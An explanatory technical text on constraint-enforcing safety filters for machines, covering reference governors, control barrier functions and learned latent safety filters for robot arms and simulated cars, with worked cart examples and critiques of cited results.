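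Kolmanovsky and Li used simulations to build a governor for a loop that is stable only near its target. From a starting value of −4, a direct command of 2.56 makes the state diverge. They simulated many combinations of state and reference and fitted four polyhedra inside the safe region. The resulting governor passed through intermediate references, which kept the loop stable and the overshoot below the limit of 3.5. This shows that a governor can protect stability as well as enforce constraints. But the simulations don't prove that the combinations between the sampled points are safe, so a set built this way is weaker evidence than a Lyapunov function.

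### The explicit governor

The explicit reference governor avoids searching for κ. It changes the reference continuously according to

dg/dt = Δ(s, g) · ρ(r, g).

Here Δ is a dynamic safety margin, which measures how far the loop would stay from violating a constraint if the reference were held constant from now on. The direction field ρ points from the current reference towards the desired one along a path of safe resting positions. The reference can move quickly when the margin is large, and it stops when the margin is zero.

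*Control Barrier Function for Linearizable Systems with High Relative Degrees from Signal Temporal Logics* (Liang, Cai and Vasile, 2023) lists the conditions that the margin Δ must satisfy. If Δ is non-negative, holding the reference constant must keep the constraints satisfied from then on, and strictly satisfied if Δ is positive. If Δ is zero, it must not become negative while the reference stays constant. When the system rests at a reference well inside the constraints, Δ must be clearly above zero, or the reference could get stuck there. Safety follows because Δ would have to pass through zero before becoming negative, and at zero the reference stops, which keeps Δ non-negative.

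For the cart, a Lyapunov function is the sum of kinetic and spring energy, V = ½v² + ½ω²(p − g)². Damping removes energy at the rate 2ζωv², so V never increases under a constant g. The cart cannot reach the wall unless V is at least ½ω²(10 − g)², the spring energy at 10 m. The difference is a safety margin for references up to 10 m:

Δ = ½ω²(10 − g)² − V.

Liang and colleagues use the same form for linear loops in general, subtracting a multiple of the Lyapunov function from the squared distance between the reference and the nearest obstacle.

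The formula takes little computation but is conservative. For a cart at rest, it allows references up to halfway between the cart and the wall. For a cart starting at 0, the limit is 5 m, compared with 8.6 m for the exact admissible set. The energy bound leaves out the energy that damping will remove during the first swing, and without damping the cart would overshoot by 100%. Even if the governor raised the reference as fast as this margin permits, the cart would take about 19 s to come within 10 cm of the wall, compared with about 8 s under the scalar governor with the exact set.

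The direction field can also cause problems. In one dimension, ρ = r − g is enough. Among obstacles, designers often build the direction field from artificial potential fields, in which the target attracts the reference and obstacles repel it. Liang and colleagues list the known weaknesses of these fields: the reference may fail to pass between two obstacles that are close together, oscillate between them or get stuck short of the target.

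### A safety margin is a barrier function

Both Δ and B are non-negative on a set that the system should not leave. Freire and Nicotra (2024), in *Using Dynamic Safety Margins as Control Barrier Functions*, prove that the resemblance is exact once the reference counts as part of the state. The enlarged system has the state (s, g), and its inputs are the machine's action a and the rate w at which the reference changes. For this system, every dynamic safety margin that meets three conditions is a control barrier function:

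- Δ is continuously differentiable.
- The set where Δ ≥ 0 is closed and bounded and lies inside the constraints, including the limits on the action.
- Wherever Δ = 0, it does not decrease while the inner loop runs with a constant reference.

The proof shows that one input always works, namely the inner loop's choice of a with w = 0. By the last condition, Δ does not fall when Δ = 0. Away from zero it may fall, but because the set is closed and bounded, the rate of fall has a maximum at each level of Δ, and this maximum shrinks to zero or below as the level approaches zero. A barrier condition that allows Δ to fall at least this fast can therefore always be met. For margins that come from a Lyapunov function, Δ never falls under a constant reference, so any decay rate λ > 0 is valid.

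This solves two problems with hand-made barriers. The margin already accounts for the action limits, so the filter cannot run out of braking power as it did with the overly optimistic B. The number of derivatives between the action and the constraint also does not matter, because the condition holds even when neither the action nor the reference currently affects Δ. Holding the reference constant serves as the backup manoeuvre, and a margin computed by simulating the loop this way is closely related to a backup-manoeuvre barrier.

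The resulting filter chooses the action and the reference rate together, keeping them as close as possible to a nominal action and a nominal direction. When the limits on the action are linear, the filter is a quadratic program that always has a solution. Safety of the trajectory still requires the regularity conditions of ordinary barrier functions.

Freire and Nicotra compared the new filter with other methods on a simulated overhead crane, with limits on the position, swing angle, payload and motor force. All the methods respected the limits. The explicit governor was the slowest to reach the target, but its computing time was too short to measure. A backup-manoeuvre barrier followed the nominal motion most closely, but with a five-second prediction it took more than five times as long to compute as the new filter. The new filter was between the other two in speed. In a second, one-dimensional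 example, the backup barrier failed when its prediction was too long, because a small numerical error made the predicted trajectory diverge to infinity.

### Using the barrier condition on the reference alone

That filter needs access to the motor, so if the inner loop is sealed, only the reference w can be adjusted. Nakano, Garone and Notomista (2026), in *Optimization-Free Constrained Control with Guaranteed Recursive Feasibility*, apply the barrier condition to the rate at which w changes and leave the inner loop unchanged. They combine all the safety margins and the limits on resting positions into one smooth function that is never larger than the smallest of them. This gives a single condition that a rate of zero always satisfies, and the smallest correction to the desired rate has a closed formula, as it does for a barrier filter with one constraint.

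On the cart, leaving out the smoothing and the separate limit on the resting position, the condition becomes

dg/dt ≤ (2ζωv² + λΔ) / (ω²(10 − p)).

The term 2ζωv² is the energy that damping removes, and it explains part of the gain over the older explicit law. When Δ is zero, the older law stops the reference, whereas the barrier condition lets it keep rising as fast as damping creates room.

The designer also no longer has to shape a repulsive field around each obstacle, because the correction follows from the slope of the barrier. In simulation, a two-joint arm reached its target past a round obstacle from 20 starting positions. The convergence proof does not cover this demonstration, because it assumes that the safe resting references form a convex set, and an obstacle in the middle makes the set non-convex. For non-convex sets, the theory guarantees safety, but the reference may stop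 short of the target. Nakano and colleagues claim performance comparable to that of earlier explicit governors, but they simulated only the new one.

### Changing the action or changing the command

*Control Barrier Corridors* (Arslan and Atanasov, 2026) identifies the main difference between the two devices as whether they override the feedback law. A barrier filter does, which can disturb the stability the law was designed to provide and leave a robot stopped in front of a pillar, while a governor leaves the law intact. If the governor stops changing the reference, the loop settles at a safe point, though that point may be short of the goal.

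Arslan and Atanasov also examine checking commands with an ordinary barrier condition. In a simpler example, a cart at position p moves toward its target g at speed k(g − p), without overshoot, and the barrier is 10 − p. The condition allows every target with k(g − p) ≤ λ(10 − p). If λ equals k, this means g ≤ 10, so every permitted target is itself safe. If λ is twice k, a cart at 0 may receive a target of 20 m, and it stays safe only if something lowers the target before the cart passes 10 m. A governor that relies on holding the old target must therefore match the decay rate λ to the speed of its loop. They prove this matching result for convex barrier functions and give versions for wheeled robots and linear systems.

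The barrier filter needs a valid barrier function B, a model of how the action moves the machine, and access to the actuators. The governor needs an inner loop that is stable at every reference it may use, a model of the machine and controller together, and a safe reference to start from. A machine with no stable resting states, such as an aircraft that must keep moving, can use a governor only if the designer can define the reference as something else, such as a speed or heading.

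Their effect on the task depends on how much of the machine's ability each one can use. For the cart with the actor asking for 10 m, the calculations give:

| Arrangement | Comes within 10 cm of the wall | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Position loop alone | just before 6.0 s | hits the wall at 1.2 m/s |
| Barrier filter on the loop's acceleration, λ = 1 | 7.2 s | stays in the envelope |
| Scalar governor, exact admissible set | 8.2 s | stops at the wall, settles at 9.9 m |
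| Governor with the energy margin | about 19 s | approaches the wall without reaching it |

The barrier filter does nothing until about 4.5 s and then brakes harder than the position loop would. The governor can slow the cart only through the loop's gentle response, so it has to limit the command from the start. A stiffer or better damped loop would reduce the difference, as long as the motor can supply the required accelerations.

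## Learning the envelope inside the world model

The cart's barrier came from a formula for its stopping distance, and its governor from the equations of its position loop. There is no such formula for a robot arm that has to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. Two cameras cannot show where every sweet is, and nobody has a usable equation for how the soft bag deforms. But a person can tell from an image whether there are sweets on the table. The latent safety filter of Nakamura and colleagues learns a margin function ℓ from images labelled this way, then uses the world model's predictions to find the envelope, which is the set of latent states from which the robot can still avoid failure.

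### From labelled images to a margin function

For the bag of sweets, the researchers recorded 1,300 trajectories at 15 images per second. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, lifted the bag safely in 150 and spilled sweets in another 150. The spills are necessary because the filter can only avoid outcomes that the world model can predict.

The first author then marked the frame where a spill began in each trajectory. All earlier frames counted as safe and all later ones as failed, so labelling the set took about two and a half hours. This shortcut works because the sweets stay spilled for the rest of the trajectory. A brief failure, such as touching a hot surface, would also need a mark where it ends.

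A small network then learns to turn a latent state into a score ℓ(z) that is positive for safe images and negative for failed ones. It minimises a hinge loss:

```
loss =  average over safe images    of  max(0, m − ℓ(z))
      + average over failed images  of  max(0, m + ℓ(z))
```

The positive constant m stops the network from giving every image a score of zero. With m = 0.75, a safe image that scores −0.5 adds 1.25 to the loss, and one that scores 2 adds nothing.

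The later paper by Nakamura and colleagues, on latent barrier functions, prints this loss with "min" where the hinge needs "max", apparently by mistake. With "min", the misclassified image in the example would add nothing to the loss, while the correctly classified one would lower it further as its score rose. The earlier paper uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and is therefore the same as the "max" above.

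### The safety equation, term by term

The score ℓ describes only the present image. To find out whether the robot can still avoid a failure, the method computes the safety value V, the lowest ℓ the robot will meet if it acts as safely as possible from now on. Without discounting, V satisfies

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) },

where z′ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action a. The maximum selects the safest action, and the minimum keeps the worst moment of the trajectory. An ordinary reinforcement-learning value adds up rewards, so a good stretch can make up for a bad one. Here nothing later can make up for a spill. For the cart with ℓ = 10 − p, V is the barrier function B used so far.

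This equation has more than one solution. If ℓ is never below −1, then V = −5 everywhere also satisfies it, although that would mean that every state is doomed. Adding a discount factor γ below 1 removes the false solutions:

V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over a of E[V(z′)] }.

If a trial solution on the right is wrong by at most some amount, the left side is wrong by at most γ times that amount. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single solution, provided ℓ is bounded. Passing the classifier's output through the function tanh keeps ℓ between −1 and 1.

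Discounting makes distant failures look less serious. Suppose ℓ is +1 until the sweets spill and −1 afterwards, and the spill will happen in k steps whatever the arm does. Working backwards from the spill gives V = 1 − 2γ^k. With γ = 0.9, V is negative only if the spill is at most 6 steps away, so an arm that is certain to spill in 7 steps counts as safe. The first latent filter used γ = 0.9999, which raises the limit to 6,931 steps, or more than seven minutes at 15 steps per second. LatentCBF, the barrier version described below, uses γ = 0.995, which gives a limit of 138 steps.

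E is the average over the predictions of a model that, like DreamerV3's, draws the next latent state at random. An average can hide a rare failure. If nine of ten predictions have V = 1 and the tenth has V = −1, the average is 0.8 and the action appears safe. Nakamura and colleagues mention taking the worst of several samples as a more cautious alternative. DINO-WM makes a single prediction, so it needs no average.

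### Training on imagined trajectories

For a system with three state variables, a computer can solve the safety equation on a grid. The latent state of the simulated car below has 544 dimensions, so no grid is possible, and two networks approximate the solution instead. The critic estimates Q(z, a), the safety value if the robot takes action a now and the safest actions afterwards. The actor learns to choose the action with the highest Q and becomes the backup policy. For each predicted transition from z to z′, the critic's training target is

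y = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), Q(z′, a′) },

where a′ is the backup policy's action in z′.

This training happens in imagination, with the world model frozen, so the robot doesn't cause any more spills. Each imagined trajectory starts from the encoding of a recorded image, because a randomly chosen latent vector might not correspond to any image the model was trained on, and the model's predictions from there would be arbitrary. For the car, the trajectories end after 25 steps, before the predictions drift too far from the data. The critic can still account for later failures because each training target includes the critic's own estimate for the next state.

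At run time, the filter predicts the latent state that would follow the nominal action. If the learned value V of that state is above a threshold, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over. In theory the threshold could be zero, but the researchers used 0.4 in simulation and 0.3 on the real arm to allow for errors in V.

A designer could instead have the critic rate the nominal action directly, without using the world model to predict its outcome. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods in simulation with five pretrained image encoders. Predicting with the world model was likely to work better when the encoder suited the model, and using the critic directly was preferable otherwise. Adjusting the encoder during safety training also substantially improved collision avoidance,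 but it changes the meaning of the latent state, so a world model trained on the old encoding has to be retrained before it can make the predictions.

### A car, two red blocks and a bag of sweets

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car for which they could compute the exact envelope. The car drives at 1 m/s, can only steer, and must avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m. The world model learned from 2,000 trajectories of random steering, using overhead images and the car's heading. The image-based filter classified states as safe or unsafe almost as accurately as a filter trained on the true position and heading. Their F1 scores, which combine missed and false detections and equal 1 for a perfect classifier, were 0.984 and 0.987 respectively. Of 250 starting states from which the exact controller could avoid the obstacle, the image-based filter's backup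 policy avoided it from 240 and the other filter's from 246.

They then trained a world model on data without any right turns. The resulting filter classed states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. This gap in the data made the filter too cautious, but a gap in the examples of failure would make it not cautious enough.

The second test filtered a DreamerV3 controller. A simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. Touching and tilting the red blocks was allowed, so a rule based on distance would not have worked. DreamerV3's reward already included a penalty for toppling. The comparison method, SQRL, learns a critic that estimates the risk of a violation and switches to a safer policy when the risk is above a threshold. Each controller had 50 runs:

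| Controller | Lifted safely | Toppled a red block | Did not lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| With SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| With SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| With the latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter reduced the number of runs with a toppled block from 18 to 10, an encouraging but modest difference for a sample of this size. In one recorded failure, V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks had started to tip, but ℓ turned negative only at step 28, when they had fallen.

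On the real arm, the 63.6% reduction in failures mentioned earlier comes from 15 lifts with the filter and 15 without. The policy trained on deliberately risky demonstrations spilled in 11 lifts without the filter and 4 with it. Three of those four spills were of a single sweet. The policy trained on careful demonstrations spilled a single sweet in one lift with the filter and in one without, so the filter did not interfere with good behaviour.

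The same filter still worked when the researchers changed the colour of the bag or covered the table with a black cloth. It failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer and hold sweets of a different weight. The researchers attribute the failure to the transition model, which has no data on how a new bag moves, even though the image encoder recognises it as a bag. An encoder can also discard a detail that matters for safety, and training on latent states cannot recover it.

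### Why this value makes a poor barrier

In theory, V can serve as a barrier function unchanged. By the undiscounted equation, V(z) is never higher than the best V available at the next step, so the backup action never lowers V and meets the barrier condition V(z′) ≥ αV(z) wherever V is non-negative. But the first latent filter uses V only to decide when to switch. Nakamura and colleagues found two obstacles when they tried to use such values for gradual correction.

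The first comes from the classifier, whose hinge loss is zero once every image is on the correct side by the margin m. Training therefore doesn't reward it for scoring a nearly spilled bag lower than one lying flat. In the extreme case for the cart, ℓ is +1 before the wall and −1 beyond it, so the undiscounted V is +1 everywhere in the envelope and −1 everywhere outside. With α = 0.9, the barrier condition requires a next value of at least 0.9, and every action that keeps the cart in the envelope for one more step meets it. At 5 m and 4 m/s, the filter would let the cart accelerate at 2 m/s², as the switching filter did. The retention factor has no effect because V does not fall gradually as the cart approaches the boundary.

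The other problem is the critic's training data, which come from the backup policy. That policy may never grasp the bag, but at run time a barrier filter has to rate actions close to the nominal one, such as dragging the bag along the table. The critic's estimates for those actions may be little better than guesses. Such errors matter less in ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses the critic only to train the actor, than in a barrier filter, which uses the critic's estimates directly.

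### How steep can the safety value be?

Nakamura and colleagues prove a bound that relates the steepness of V to that of ℓ. A function's Lipschitz constant L is the most it can change per unit of distance between two states. Write L_ℓ and L_V for the constants of ℓ and the discounted V. L_f is the corresponding constant of the dynamics, which limits how far apart two nearby states can be after one step under the same action. If γL_f is below 1, then

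L_V ≤ L_ℓ · max{ 1, (1 − γ) / (1 − γL_f) }.

To see why, compare V at two states a distance d apart. Each value is (1 − γ) times ℓ plus γ times the minimum of the present margin and the best future value. The two minima differ by at most the larger of the difference between the present margins and the difference between the best future values.

If the gap between the present margins is larger, both shares differ by at most L_ℓ·d in proportion, so L_V ≤ L_ℓ.

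If the gap between the future values is larger, take the best action for the state with the higher future value and apply it in both. The next states are at most L_f·d apart, so their values differ by at most L_V·L_f·d. Altogether,

L_V ≤ (1 − γ)L_ℓ + γL_f·L_V.

Moving the last term to the left and dividing by 1 − γL_f gives the second part of the bound. The division requires γL_f to be below 1, and the proof also assumes that V has a finite Lipschitz constant.

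For γ = 0.9 and L_f = 1.05, the factor is 0.1/0.055, or about 1.82, so V can be at most 1.82 times as steep as ℓ. But LatentCBF used γ = 0.995 in training, and at that value the theorem applies only if L_f is below about 1.005. The simulated car in its experiments moves at 1 m/s with steps of 0.1 s, which gives an L_f of about 1.05 in metres and radians, so it does not meet this condition. L_f is unknown for a neural network's latent dynamics, and contact between objects can make it very large. The researchers acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold in a latent space and use the theorem as motivation.

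The theorem also shows only that a smooth margin function ℓ leads to a smooth value V. The paper concludes the converse, that a smooth value requires a smooth margin function, but an upper bound cannot establish this because a steep ℓ might still produce a gentle V. The cart with the ±1 classifier is better evidence that a steep margin function can ruin the barrier.

### Smoother margins and more relevant training data

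LatentCBF replaces the classifier's loss with one borrowed from Wasserstein GANs, a type of image generator in which one network learns to tell real images from generated ones. Here the network separates safe from failed latent states, using the same labels as before:

```
loss =  w1 · (average ℓ over failed states − average ℓ over safe states)
      + w2 · average of (‖∇ℓ(ẑ)‖ − β)²
      + w3 · hinge loss with m = 0
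```

The first term pushes safe and failed scores apart. The second, the gradient penalty, is computed at a random point ẑ on the straight line between a safe and a failed latent state, and penalises any difference between the slope of ℓ there and a target β. Together the two terms make the score change gradually between safe and failed states instead of jumping. They don't fix the overall level of the scores, because adding 5 to every score would change neither the difference between the averages nor the slope. The hinge loss fixes that level by putting zero between the scores of safe and failed images.

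The ramp measures distance in latent space, which may not correspond to centimetres or to the risk of a spill. A point halfway between two encoded images may not correspond to any possible scene. But the penalty makes ℓ much smoother. On the simulated car's trajectories, it reduced the largest single-step change in ℓ from an average of 1.2 to 0.17. The F1 score for recognising failures was 0.991, compared with 0.981 for the plain classifier.

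To improve the critic, LatentCBF starts half of its 8-step imagined trajectories with the backup policy and half with the nominal policy, so that the critic has data on both evasive and task actions. According to the paper's description of the stored data, the next action a′ in a task trajectory also comes from the nominal policy. If the target uses that action, the critic estimates how safe it is for the robot to continue the task. Its estimates would then be more cautious, because continuing the task can't be safer than taking the best evasive action.

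The filter itself compares the critic's ratings of different actions in the present state. With τ for a small positive threshold and π for the backup policy, an action passes if

Q(z, a) − τ ≥ α (Q(z, π(z)) − τ).

The right-hand side contains the backup action's rating, which is the highest available if the networks are accurate. The condition therefore limits how much of the best available safety the proposed action can give up. Without discounting, Q(z, a) is never higher than the value of the next state, so an action that passes also meets the ordinary barrier condition for V − τ. With γ below 1, this argument is only approximate, because V can fall slightly even under the best action, as in the example of the spill k steps away. If even the backup action rates below τ, the condition rejects every action, and the filter executes the backup policy.

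For the car, the filter tries 25 evenly spaced turn rates plus the actions of both policies. The robot arm's actions have seven dimensions, which would make an even grid far too large, so the filter tries 400 points along each of 19 lines through the action space. Many of these lines run from the nominal action to the backup action or to zero, and some of those vary only the movement in one direction. The filter cannot find a useful correction that lies off these lines.

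### What the barrier filter gained over switching

The earlier comparison of the two filters on the simulated car used the value function trained with the gradient penalty. The table adds the results for the plain classifier, also over 100 trajectories and with α = 0.95 for the barrier filters:

| Margin function | Filter | Average override of the turn rate | Trajectories without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
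| Plain classifier | Switching | 1.5 | 97% |
| Plain classifier | Barrier | 1.3 | 97% |
| With gradient penalty | Switching | 2.0 | 100% |
| With gradient penalty | Barrier | 1.1 | 100% |

The paper's headline 45% reduction in override size compares the last two rows, which use the same value function. Compared with switching based on the plain classifier, the reduction is about 27%. The average covers only the moments when a filter intervened, so a filter that makes many small corrections can score well even if it changes the trajectory as much overall. Lowering α from 0.95 to 0.7 raised the average override from 1.1 to 1.3 with the gradient penalty and made no difference with the plain classifier. This agrees with the cart example, in which a saturated value made α irrelevant.

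In one test on the real arm, the robot held the bag by its closed end and repeated a fixed diagonal lift that always spilled without a filter. The switching filter barely let the arm move. LatentCBF removed the upward part of the motion and let the arm slide the bag along the table. A version trained without the nominal policy's trajectories moved erratically and spilled in 20% of trials, so the mixed training data mattered for both safety and smoothness.

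The success rates of 80% and 38% mentioned earlier come from trials with a policy trained by imitation, 20 from each of three starting positions. The table shows how often the arm lifted the bag without spilling from each position:

| Filter | Start where the policy is unsafe | Start where it is safe | Start where it varies | All 60 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 15% | 38% |
| Switching | 10% | 100% | 5% | 38% |
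| Barrier, plain classifier | 0% | 100% | 15% | 38% |
| Barrier, LatentCBF | 100% | 100% | 40% | 80% |

LatentCBF had 25 more successes than the switching filter, and 18 of those additional successes came from the first starting position. From the third position, it did not lift the bag in 60% of trials. The researchers attribute some of these stalls to the corrections, which moved the arm into situations that the imitation policy had not learned to handle. A safe envelope doesn't prevent such stalls, because the task policy must still be able to complete the task from states inside it.

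If the trials are independent and equally risky, zero spills in 60 trials puts the upper 95% confidence limit on each filter's true spill rate at about 5%. The evidence is somewhat weaker because the unfiltered policy never spilled from the second starting position either. The other 40 trials alone give a limit of about 7%. A robot that lifted a hundred bags a day could spill several a day without contradicting these results. Nakamura and colleagues say that the learned representation, dynamics and value rule out formal guarantees.

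### Learning a barrier directly

Latent reachability needs labels only for failures and computes the envelope from them. *Safety Certification in the Latent space using Control Barrier Functions* (Anand and Kolathaya, 2025) instead trains a barrier function and a controller together, without solving the safety equation. Anand and Kolathaya first train a world model with the DINOv2 encoder on 50,000 random transitions, then label clearly safe and clearly unsafe states and leave the rest unlabelled. For a pendulum that has to stay upright, "safe" means within 15° of vertical and slower than 0.25 rad/s, and "unsafe" means beyond 90° or faster than 1.5 rad/s.

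In the sign convention used for the cart, which is the opposite of the paper's, the loss penalises the barrier network when B is negative on a safe sample or positive on an unsafe one. A second term covers all samples, including unlabelled ones, and penalises any drop in B between the current state and the state the world model predicts after the controller's action. A third term applies the barrier condition with a factor α to recorded safe states, and the last keeps the controller close to a reference controller. Ames and colleagues criticised the second term's rule, that B must never fall, as too restrictive in the interior of the envelope.

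The method needs few labels, but a "safe" label means that the system can stay safe from that state on, which is much harder to judge from an image than whether something has already been spilled. In the paper's car example, the unsafe region is a square that extends 0.7 units from the centre, and the safe samples include every heading at positions just outside a square that extends 0.9 units. A car driving from there straight at the unsafe square at 1 unit per second has 0.2 units in which to turn away, so it needs a turn rate of at least 5 rad/s. If it can't turn that fast, some of the "safe" labels are wrong, and the training can't detect this. Nakamura and colleagues make the same general objection to latent barriers that require a known safe set.

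Anand and Kolathaya's plots show that the barrier separates the two regions and that the learned controller steers around the obstacle. They report no failure rates and state that the method gives no formal guarantee. Even zero loss would show only that the conditions hold at the sampled states under the world model's predictions.

An older approach, the in-distribution barrier functions of Castañeda and colleagues (2023), needs no safety labels. Nakamura and colleagues cite it as a forerunner. It keeps a system close to the states in its training data, as represented in a learned latent space. This is reasonable if the data contain only good behaviour, but 150 of the recorded trajectories with the sweets end in a spill, so a spill would count as familiar. More recent filters use both safety labels and closeness to the training data, and treat states where the world model is unreliable as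 a further kind of failure.

### Choosing the constraint at run time

All the filters described so far have constraints that are fixed during training. A robot that sweeps objects across a table may have to keep them out of one area today and another tomorrow, and training a new classifier and value function for each area would take too long. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the constraint with an image of the unwanted outcome. The encoder turns this image into a latent state z_c, and the margin function becomes the negative similarity between the present state and z_c, so the margin falls as the scene becomes more like the unwanted outcome.

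Similarity in the world model's own latent space proved a poor measure of whether objects are in the same places, since two images can be similar because of the lighting, for instance. Agrawal and colleagues therefore train a projector, a network that maps latent states to vectors whose similarity reflects the positions of the objects. They then train the value function as before, except that each imagined trajectory has a randomly chosen image from the data as its constraint. The critic and the backup policy receive that image's latent state as an extra input.

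The designer still has to decide how similar is too similar. AnySafe sets this threshold by conformal calibration on image pairs that people or a simulator labelled as similar. The target detection rate was 99.5% for the simulated car and 90% for the robot arm. The filter applies the same threshold to V. This would be correct if V were an exact solution, because subtracting a constant from ℓ in the safety equation subtracts the same constant from V. The same property lets a user change the threshold without retraining. But the statistical guarantee covers only the similarity judgement, and Agrawal and colleagues assume that the errors in the learned V are small.

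Tests on the simulated car used 50 different constraint images. From states where an exact controller could stay safe, the flexible filter's backup policy stayed safe 92.4% of the time, compared with 90.8% for a latent filter trained on a single fixed constraint. However, the flexible filter classed 8.2% of unsafe states as safe, twice the fixed filter's 4.1%. Without the projector, the flexible filter's error rate rose to 48%.

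When a real robot arm swept chocolates, the objects were in the forbidden region in fewer than 2% of the recorded states. When the researchers chose a forbidden region between two that fixed filters had learned, only AnySafe detected the danger. The constraint image has to fall within the range of scenes in the world model's training data, and the projector needs detailed labels of object positions. For the arm, Agrawal and colleagues labelled 300 trajectories to train the projector and 4,000 images to calibrate the threshold.

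Language would be more convenient than an image for specifying a constraint such as "don't touch the glass". *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) uses a pretrained model that controls robots according to written instructions to encode the camera images, the robot's own state and a written constraint together. The critic and the backup policy both receive this encoding, so one critic can rate the same scene differently under different constraints and handle several constraints in one sentence. If the nominal action's rating is below a fixed threshold, the filter samples actions from the backup policy and small variations of the nominal action. It then executes the action closest to the nominal one among those that pass the threshold. This keeps the correction small, as in LatentCBF, but the filter has no retention factor to make it intervene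 gradually.

The filter reduced violations in simulated tasks such as stacking blocks and wiping a table. Tabbara and colleagues report that the improvement partly carried over to constraints that were not in the training data.

Training also requires a margin function for each written constraint. A designer can calculate this function from object positions when the constraint is to avoid a known obstacle, but not when it is to avoid leaving a container unstable. In such cases, a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, could judge whether a given scene violates the constraint. Eleven of these models were tested on images from 5,000 simulated trajectories, 88.6% of which contain a violation. Any systematic mistake in the answers would become part of the failure set, so even if the critic learned the envelope accurately, it would be the envelope for the wrong constraint.

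## Barrier guarantees when the model error is bounded

At best, a learned barrier filter satisfies its condition only in the world model. The real machine ends up in a slightly different state than the model predicts. If the designer can bound that difference, a short calculation gives how far the machine can leave the envelope and how large a safety margin it needs.

### From a one-step error to a margin

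At each step the filter picks an action for which B(ẑ′) ≥ αB(z), where ẑ′ is the predicted next latent state. Write z′ for the latent state that the encoder produces once the machine has moved. Suppose z′ and ẑ′ are never more than ε apart, and B changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then

B(z′) ≥ B(ẑ′) − Lε ≥ αB(z) − Lε.

Let m = Lε/(1 − α). If B(z) is at least −m, then B(z′) is at least −αm − Lε, which equals −m. So the set B ≥ −m is invariant for the real system, provided the filter can meet its condition everywhere in that set. The original envelope, B ≥ 0, may not be invariant.

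With L = 1 and ε = 0.02, the margin m is 0.2 for α = 0.9 and 0.04 for α = 0.5, so the filter that intervenes earlier needs the larger margin. Outside the envelope, the barrier condition requires B to recover a share 1 − α of its deficit at each step. At α = 0.9 this is a tenth, so the deficit has to reach 0.2 before the required recovery offsets an error of 0.02. LatentCBF, the barrier filter for the bag of sweets, used α = 0.95 in simulation, which makes the margin 20 times Lε. If B can't exceed 1, Lε must then stay below 0.05 for any of the envelope to remain.

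The calculation assumes that every error has the maximum size and lowers B as much as possible. A single error of 0.02 lowers B by only 0.02, and its effect shrinks by a factor of α at each later step. Because the filter re-encodes the situation at every step, it needs a bound only on one-step errors, whereas a governor needs a bound on errors over its whole prediction horizon.

Only the product Lε can be compared between encoders, because doubling every latent coordinate doubles ε and halves L.

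In continuous time, ε bounds the error in the predicted rate of change of the latent state. The barrier then obeys dB/dt ≥ −λB − Lε, and the margin is Lε/λ. This agrees with the discrete result for short steps, because 1 − α is about λΔt and the error per step is about εΔt. Faster updates therefore leave the margin unchanged if the error builds up over time, but enlarge it if the error is jitter in the encoding, which doesn't shrink with the step. With a jitter of 0.02 and L = 1, going from 10 to 100 steps per second at the same λ raises the margin from 0.2 to about 1.9.

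*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) estimated such margins for learned encoders of a cartpole, a cart that balances a pole. With λ = 4, the margin for model error averaged 0.20 for one set of encoders and 0.35 for another, on a barrier that can't exceed 1. In the second set, all 30 encoders left some usable region at λ = 8, but only 3 did at λ = 1. These counts also account for what the encoder discards. All these figures are estimated from samples, so they indicate the size of the problem but are not guarantees.

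### Shifting the barrier and checking it again

To keep the machine inside the original envelope, the designer can subtract the margin from the barrier and let the filter enforce the condition on B − m. The guarantee then says that B − m never falls below −m, which means that B stays non-negative. Writing out the new condition gives

B(ẑ′) − m ≥ α(B(z) − m), or B(ẑ′) ≥ αB(z) + Lε.

Shifting the barrier by m is therefore the same as tightening the filter's constraint by Lε.

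The new condition is harder to meet because, at B = 0, it requires an action that makes B rise by Lε in the model, while the old one only required an action that keeps B from falling. Mootz and colleagues point out that the designer has to verify the inequality again after the shift, and the cart example shows what can happen if this isn't done.

On the wet floor from earlier, the brakes deliver 1 m/s² instead of the 2 m/s² in the model. At full braking, the predicted speed is off by 0.1 m/s after one 0.1 s step, so ε is about 0.1. For B = 10 − p − v²/4 and speeds up to 4 m/s, L is about 2.24. With α = 0.9, the margin is also about 2.24 m. A cart that starts exactly at that margin, at 3.76 m and 4 m/s, needs 8 m to stop but has only 6.24 m. It hits the wall at about 1.9 m/s, even though the filter brakes fully from the first moment.

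The margin was calculated correctly, but the shifted barrier was not valid. After one step, B is below 2.24, and the condition requires an action that raises B in the model. Even full braking only keeps B constant at that point. The cart has no stronger action to make up for the error, so no margin computed this way protects it.

### A larger safe set or a tighter constraint

Control engineers studied both forms of this result before anyone applied it to world models. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) calls a set input-to-state safe if a larger set containing it stays invariant under bounded disturbances. The larger set grows with the size of the disturbance and shrinks to the original set as the disturbance vanishes. In the calculation above, the model error is the disturbance, and B ≥ −m defines the larger set.

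An example from Kolathaya and Ames shows that this property does not always hold. A state x changes at the rate −x + x²u, where u is the control input, and it has to stay at or below 2. With u = 0, x shrinks and stays safe. But if a disturbance adds 1 to the input, x grows from 2 to infinity in about 0.7 time units. The disturbance is multiplied by x², so its effect on the barrier has no fixed upper bound. Kolathaya and Ames replace u = 0 with u = −x², which pushes back hardest where the disturbance has the most effect. Under the same disturbance, x then never exceeds 2.25. The latent version avoids the problem by assuming that L and ε hold over the whole region.

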